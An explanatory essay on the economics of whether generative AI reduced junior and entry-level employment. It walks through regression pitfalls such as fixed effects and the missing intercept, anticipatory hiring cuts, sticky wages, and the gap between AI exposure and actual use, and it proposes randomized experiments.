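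Lambert and Schindler's data offer a partial test of whether remote work and AI reinforced each other. If so, the junior share should have fallen by more than the sum of their separate effects in occupations with high exposure to both. Three of their four main analyses showed no sign of this. The fourth, of hires by state and occupation, showed a combined effect smaller than the sum.

That counts against a strong interaction up to 2025, but firms may have adopted AI too late for the data to show one. Deming notes that only 5.4% of US firms had adopted AI by early 2024 and suggests May 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent Claude Code, as a better starting point than ChatGPT's release. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, so the data include only a few months of hiring after Claude Code's release.

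## If AI did cause the gap, would that prove it replaces beginners?

Proof that AI caused the whole gap would show only that AI had changed young workers' employment relative to that of some other group. Even if researchers had ruled out interest rates, remote work, education and every other confounder, they would still not know whether AI had lowered demand for beginners, how many beginners it had left without work, or whether the change would last.

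### Four explanations for one ratio

Suppose AI reduces a firm's ratio of juniors to seniors to 0.82 times its previous level. At least four different changes could produce that number:

| Effect of AI | Juniors | Seniors | Change in ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces juniors only | −18% | None | 0.82/1.00 = 0.82 |
| Raises demand for seniors only | None | +22% | 1.00/1.22 = 0.82 |
| Raises demand for both | +10% | +34% | 1.10/1.34 = 0.82 |
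| Replaces both | −30% | −15% | 0.70/0.85 = 0.82 |

In the third row, AI is a complement to juniors, yet they fall behind seniors by as much as in the first.

A triple difference can't tell these cases apart. In simplified form, the one that Hosseini and Lichtinger estimate is

$$\log L_{ist}=\gamma_{it}+b\,(J_s\times A_i\times P_t)+\dots+e_{ist}$$

where $L_{ist}$ is the number of workers of seniority $s$ at firm $i$ in quarter $t$. $J_s$ is 1 for juniors, $A_i$ is 1 for adopters and $P_t$ is 1 after 2022. The term $\gamma_{it}$ is a *fixed effect*, a number that the regression chooses freely for each firm in each quarter and adds to both its junior and its senior employment.

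In the first row of the table, log employment falls by 0.20 for juniors and doesn't change for seniors, so the regression leaves $\gamma$ unchanged and sets $b$ to −0.20. In the second row, log employment doesn't change for juniors and rises by 0.20 for seniors, so the regression raises $\gamma$ by 0.20 and again sets $b$ to −0.20. The estimates for the two cases differ only in $\gamma$, which researchers normally ignore.

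They include $\gamma$ because it absorbs shocks to the whole firm, such as the loss of a big client. But if AI cuts the firm's costs and the firm grows, $\gamma$ absorbs that growth too.

Hosseini and Lichtinger also estimate the changes for juniors and seniors separately, without these fixed effects. Those results look most like the first row, because junior employment fell at adopters while senior employment stayed on its earlier trend. However, shocks to particular firms could more easily bias these estimates, which still measure changes relative to non-adopters.

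The within-firm estimates from the ADP payroll records have a similar limitation, because a decline could mean that a firm has fewer young analysts or that it has more young warehouse workers.

### Why finding another job makes the gap bigger

Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each employ 1,000 young workers, and 100 move from exposed jobs to less exposed ones. Exposed occupations now employ 900 and less exposed occupations employ 1,100. Since 900/1,100 is about 0.82, the gap is about 18%, although nobody is out of work.

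If those 100 people had lost their jobs and found nothing else, employment would be 900 and 1,000, and the gap would be 10%. So the measured gap is almost twice as large when the workers find new jobs as when they don't.

The actual changes in the ADP records look a lot like the first case. For every 100 young workers in November 2022, exposed occupations lost 6.3 and the others gained 4.3, so the total fell by only 2. If all 4.3 would otherwise have worked in exposed occupations, moves between occupations would account for about two-thirds of the loss.

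Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the rate of switching between exposure groups had barely changed. That doesn't settle the question, because a graduate who can't find work as an analyst and starts out as a shop assistant is never counted as switching.

If many young workers had taken jobs in less exposed occupations instead of more exposed ones, their employment in the less exposed occupations should have grown unusually fast. It grew 10%, which was in the middle of the range for all age groups. This is some evidence against a large shift, though without one, young workers might have done worse than older ones in a weak hiring market.

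### The missing intercept

The same difficulty affects any attempt to go from a gap to AI's effect on the whole economy. Consider a simple regression of employment growth on exposure:

$$g_o=a+b\,E_o+e_o$$

The slope $b$ measures how employment growth differs between more and less exposed occupations. The intercept $a$ is growth where exposure is zero. If AI changes employment in all occupations equally, the change goes into $a$, along with every other economy-wide influence. Economists call this the *missing intercept* problem.

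The table applies this to young workers in the ADP records. It assumes that employment in both groups of occupations would have grown at the same rate without AI, so AI causes the entire gap in every row.

| Growth without AI | Effect on exposed jobs | Effect on less exposed jobs | Effect on all young employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20% | −31 points | −10 points | −22 points |
| +10% | −21 points | None | −12 points |
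| +4% | −15 points | +6 points | −6 points |
| −2% | −9 points | +12 points | None |

The 19% figure corresponds to the second row, where AI has no effect on less exposed jobs. But the difference between the groups is 21 points in every row, so measuring it more precisely would not help determine which row is correct. The last column depends only on what total employment would have been without AI, which cannot be determined by comparing the groups.

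Truth on the Market's *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression* (2025) gives the general rule that the effect on the affected group equals the measured gap plus the cause's effect on the comparison group. In the third row, that is −21 + 6 = −15.

AI could raise or lower employment in less exposed jobs. Analysts who lose their jobs eat out less, so restaurants need fewer waiters, and the gap then understates the total loss. But if AI makes accounting cheaper, customers have more money for restaurants. Governments and central banks may also respond if AI weakens hiring. If the Federal Reserve cut interest rates, employment would recover in both groups, and the gap might not change.

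Comparisons between firms have the same problem. Suppose a firm that spends heavily on AI wins customers from a competitor, so it hires ten more beginners and the competitor hires ten fewer. The comparison would show a large gain from AI, even though the total number of jobs hasn't changed. This could explain some of the entry-level growth that Kharazian and colleagues found at heavy AI spenders. For this reason, Hosseini and Lichtinger caution that their results don't necessarily apply to the whole economy.

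Economists faced this problem before generative AI. In a 2013 study, Autor, Dorn and Hanson attributed a quarter of the decline in US manufacturing employment to competition from imports. Benjamin Moll's lecture slides *From Cross-section to Aggregates* explain that this estimate was made by scaling up differences between regions, which is valid only under strong assumptions.

Matthes, Nagasaka and Schwartzman (2025), in *Estimating the Missing Intercept*, recover the intercept by combining differences between regions with changes over time. They apply the method to government spending and stock returns, which have both risen and fallen many times, so their effects can be separated from those of other events. This would be much harder for generative AI, which has arrived only once.

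### Cutting hiring before AI can do the work

Junior employment at firms that adopted AI started to fall in early 2023, when few firms could have automated much with generative AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over later. Their paper models how this could happen.

In the model, a firm chooses how many juniors to employ this year and next. Each costs a wage $w$ and a hiring cost $c$, and dismissing one next year costs $\phi$. Normally, the firm hires until the last junior produces just enough to cover $w+c$. If it expects to dismiss people next year, hiring one more junior also means paying for one more dismissal, so the condition becomes

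$$\text{output of the last junior hired}=w+c+\beta\phi$$

where $\beta$ converts next year's costs into today's money.

Suppose the wage is $60,000, hiring costs $10,000, dismissal costs $7,000 and, for simplicity, $\beta=1$. The expected dismissal raises the cost of a junior by 10%, from $70,000 to $77,000. If output grows with the square root of the number of juniors, the firm employs 17% fewer of them this year, before AI has done any of their work.

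This happens only if employers expect AI to have a fairly large effect on juniors' work. Dismissing a junior next year would save the firm $60,000 in pay but cost $7,000, so it keeps any junior who produces at least $53,000. The last junior hired produces $77,000 this year. With these numbers, the firm expects dismissals only if it thinks AI will reduce the value of a junior's work by more than 31%.

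(Hosseini and Lichtinger's simplest version represents better AI as higher productivity next year, which in that version would make the firm want more juniors. The argument needs AI to make an extra junior less valuable, as in their second version, where it takes over some of the tasks.)

The model also leaves out people who quit. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's data, the average adopter loses about a fifth of its juniors each year. A firm that expected to need 20% fewer juniors next year could wait and then stop replacing those who leave. Avoiding the cost of dismissals is therefore a weaker reason to cut hiring early than it is in the model, though firms may also cut early because they don't want to train people for work that is about to disappear.

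Some indirect evidence suggests that expectations mattered. Mentions of AI in companies' calls with investors tripled between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2023, and several large companies publicly linked changes in hiring to AI that year. But Hosseini and Lichtinger say they can't test this explanation directly.

Executives also expect more from AI than they have seen. In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), the four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm so far, though the American executives expected job cuts. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that most firms still made only shallow use of AI, mainly through subscriptions. On balance, firms expected small job losses, and larger companies planned the bigger cuts in routine clerical work.

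If employers have overestimated AI, they will run short of junior workers and start hiring them again. Hosseini and Lichtinger write that the decline in junior employment "may ultimately prove temporary" in that case. AI would still have caused the gap, in the sense that the gap would not have appeared without ChatGPT, but AI would never have done the beginners' work. If employers' expectations are right, the early decline would be the start of a lasting one. Employment data so far would look the same in both cases.

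### Pay now and pay later

A fall in demand for beginners should lower their wages, but pay data may not settle the question because wages are *sticky*, meaning that they adjust slowly, especially downward. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hazell and Taska that found this even in pay for new hires.

Suppose employers want 10% fewer juniors at current pay. A 1% fall in pay would raise the number they want by 1% and reduce the number of people willing to do the work by 0.5%.

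| | Junior pay | Junior employment |
|---|---|---|
| Pay can't fall | No change | −10% |
| Pay adjusts fully | −6.7% | −3.3% |

Both rows show the same fall in demand, so stable pay among young workers is weak evidence against substitution. For the same reason, an employment gap measured in the first few years may shrink later as pay adjusts, even if AI remains just as good a substitute.

Over a longer period, senior pay becomes misleading too, because today's beginners later become experienced workers. Imagine a profession that hires 100 beginners a year, who each work for 40 years and count as experienced after ten. It has 3,000 experienced workers. If hiring falls permanently to 80 a year, that number stays the same for a decade and then drops by 20 a year. After 20 years it is 2,800, or 6.7% lower. If employers' demand for experienced workers has an elasticity of 1, their pay will be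 about 7% higher.

In this example, the reward for experience grows because there are fewer experienced workers. AI does nothing to raise demand for them, but someone looking only at pay might conclude that it complements experience. Employment helps separate the two explanations, since the number of experienced workers should rise if demand for them grows and fall if their supply shrinks.

A scarcity of senior workers can't explain much of the change in senior pay since 2022, because people who missed out on a first job in 2023 would mostly still be in their twenties. Scarcity could affect pay sooner in fields such as software, where people reach senior positions after a few years.

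### Exposure and actual use

Exposure scores measure what AI could do, so even a perfect study of exposure would not quite measure the effects of AI use. According to a Brookings review of the research, many occupations rank differently on exposure and on use. Several clerical jobs, for example, score high on exposure but low on current use.

This mismatch can make other causes look like an effect of AI. If remote work reduces the need for clerks, the job losses would look like an effect of AI in a regression on exposure, even though hardly anyone in those jobs uses it.

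Poor information about AI use also makes it hard to interpret studies that find no effect. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) starts from surveys in which employed Americans spent 4.1% to 6.3% of their work hours using generative AI and reported saving 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours. That is about 0.36 hours saved per hour of use. If employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, employment would fall by about 0.36% for each percentage point of work time spent using AI.

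Two re-estimated comparisons of employment in more and less exposed occupations could rule out only effects above 0.39% and 0.45%, respectively. The results are therefore compatible both with no job losses and with employers having cut jobs for every hour saved.

The calculation assumes that use is proportional to exposure, which may be far from true. Meng and Chen estimate that, across 22 broad occupation groups, hours of AI use rise with exposure only about a quarter as fast as they would if use were proportional, though this estimate is very imprecise.

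These small time savings could also cause a large gap among young workers, even if AI is no better at their work than at anyone else's. Suppose AI saves everyone in a firm 2% of their time, and the firm cuts its workforce by 2% by hiring fewer beginners, without dismissing anyone. People aged 22 to 25 make up 7.4% of workers in the ADP sample. If they account for the whole cut, their number falls by 2/7.4, or 27%. If they account for half, it falls by about 14%.

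AI substitutes for labor in this example, but beginners lose out because of how firms shrink, not because AI overlaps more with their tasks. Evidence that AI takes over junior tasks in particular would count against this explanation. The best such evidence is that tasks exposed to AI have declined in advertisements for junior jobs, but the decline is only marginally significant.

### Designs that would answer more of the question

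A company could introduce AI in its offices in random order and use payroll records to track hiring, departures and pay by age and seniority. With a random order, an office's growth or decline would not determine when it got AI. Counting juniors and seniors separately, and comparing each count with those in offices without AI, would show which group had changed. The company would have to assign AI to whole offices rather than individual workers, because managers decide how many people to hire for a team.

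Offices that knew they were next in line might cut hiring early, however, and the experiment would not show what happened to people the company no longer hired. For that, researchers could randomize twice. They would first choose cities at random and then offer AI to a random half of the firms in them. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Firms | Average number of juniors |
|---|---|
| In cities with no offers | 100 |
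| Offered AI | 88 |
| Not offered AI, in the same cities | 106 |

Comparing firms within the same cities gives a 17% gap in junior employment between those that got AI and those that didn't. Comparing these cities with cities where no firm was offered AI shows that AI reduced junior employment by 12% at the firms that got it and raised it by 6% at their neighbors, an average loss of only 3%. The second comparison therefore measures the net effect on a city's junior employment. It would still miss effects that reach every city, such as a change in interest rates, and it could be distorted if firms without an offer bought AI on their own.

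Existing studies have parts of these designs. The Alibaba experiment randomized access to AI, but it measured how well customer service agents worked, not how many people the company hired. Hosseini and Lichtinger, and Kharazian and colleagues, both follow employment, but the firms they study chose whether and when to adopt AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have payroll records, but they can't match them to outside data on adoption because the firms are anonymous.

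Hosseini and Lichtinger's May 2026 literature review covers experiments on productivity and comparisons of firms that chose to adopt AI. It mentions no study that randomized access to AI and then followed hiring in payroll records.
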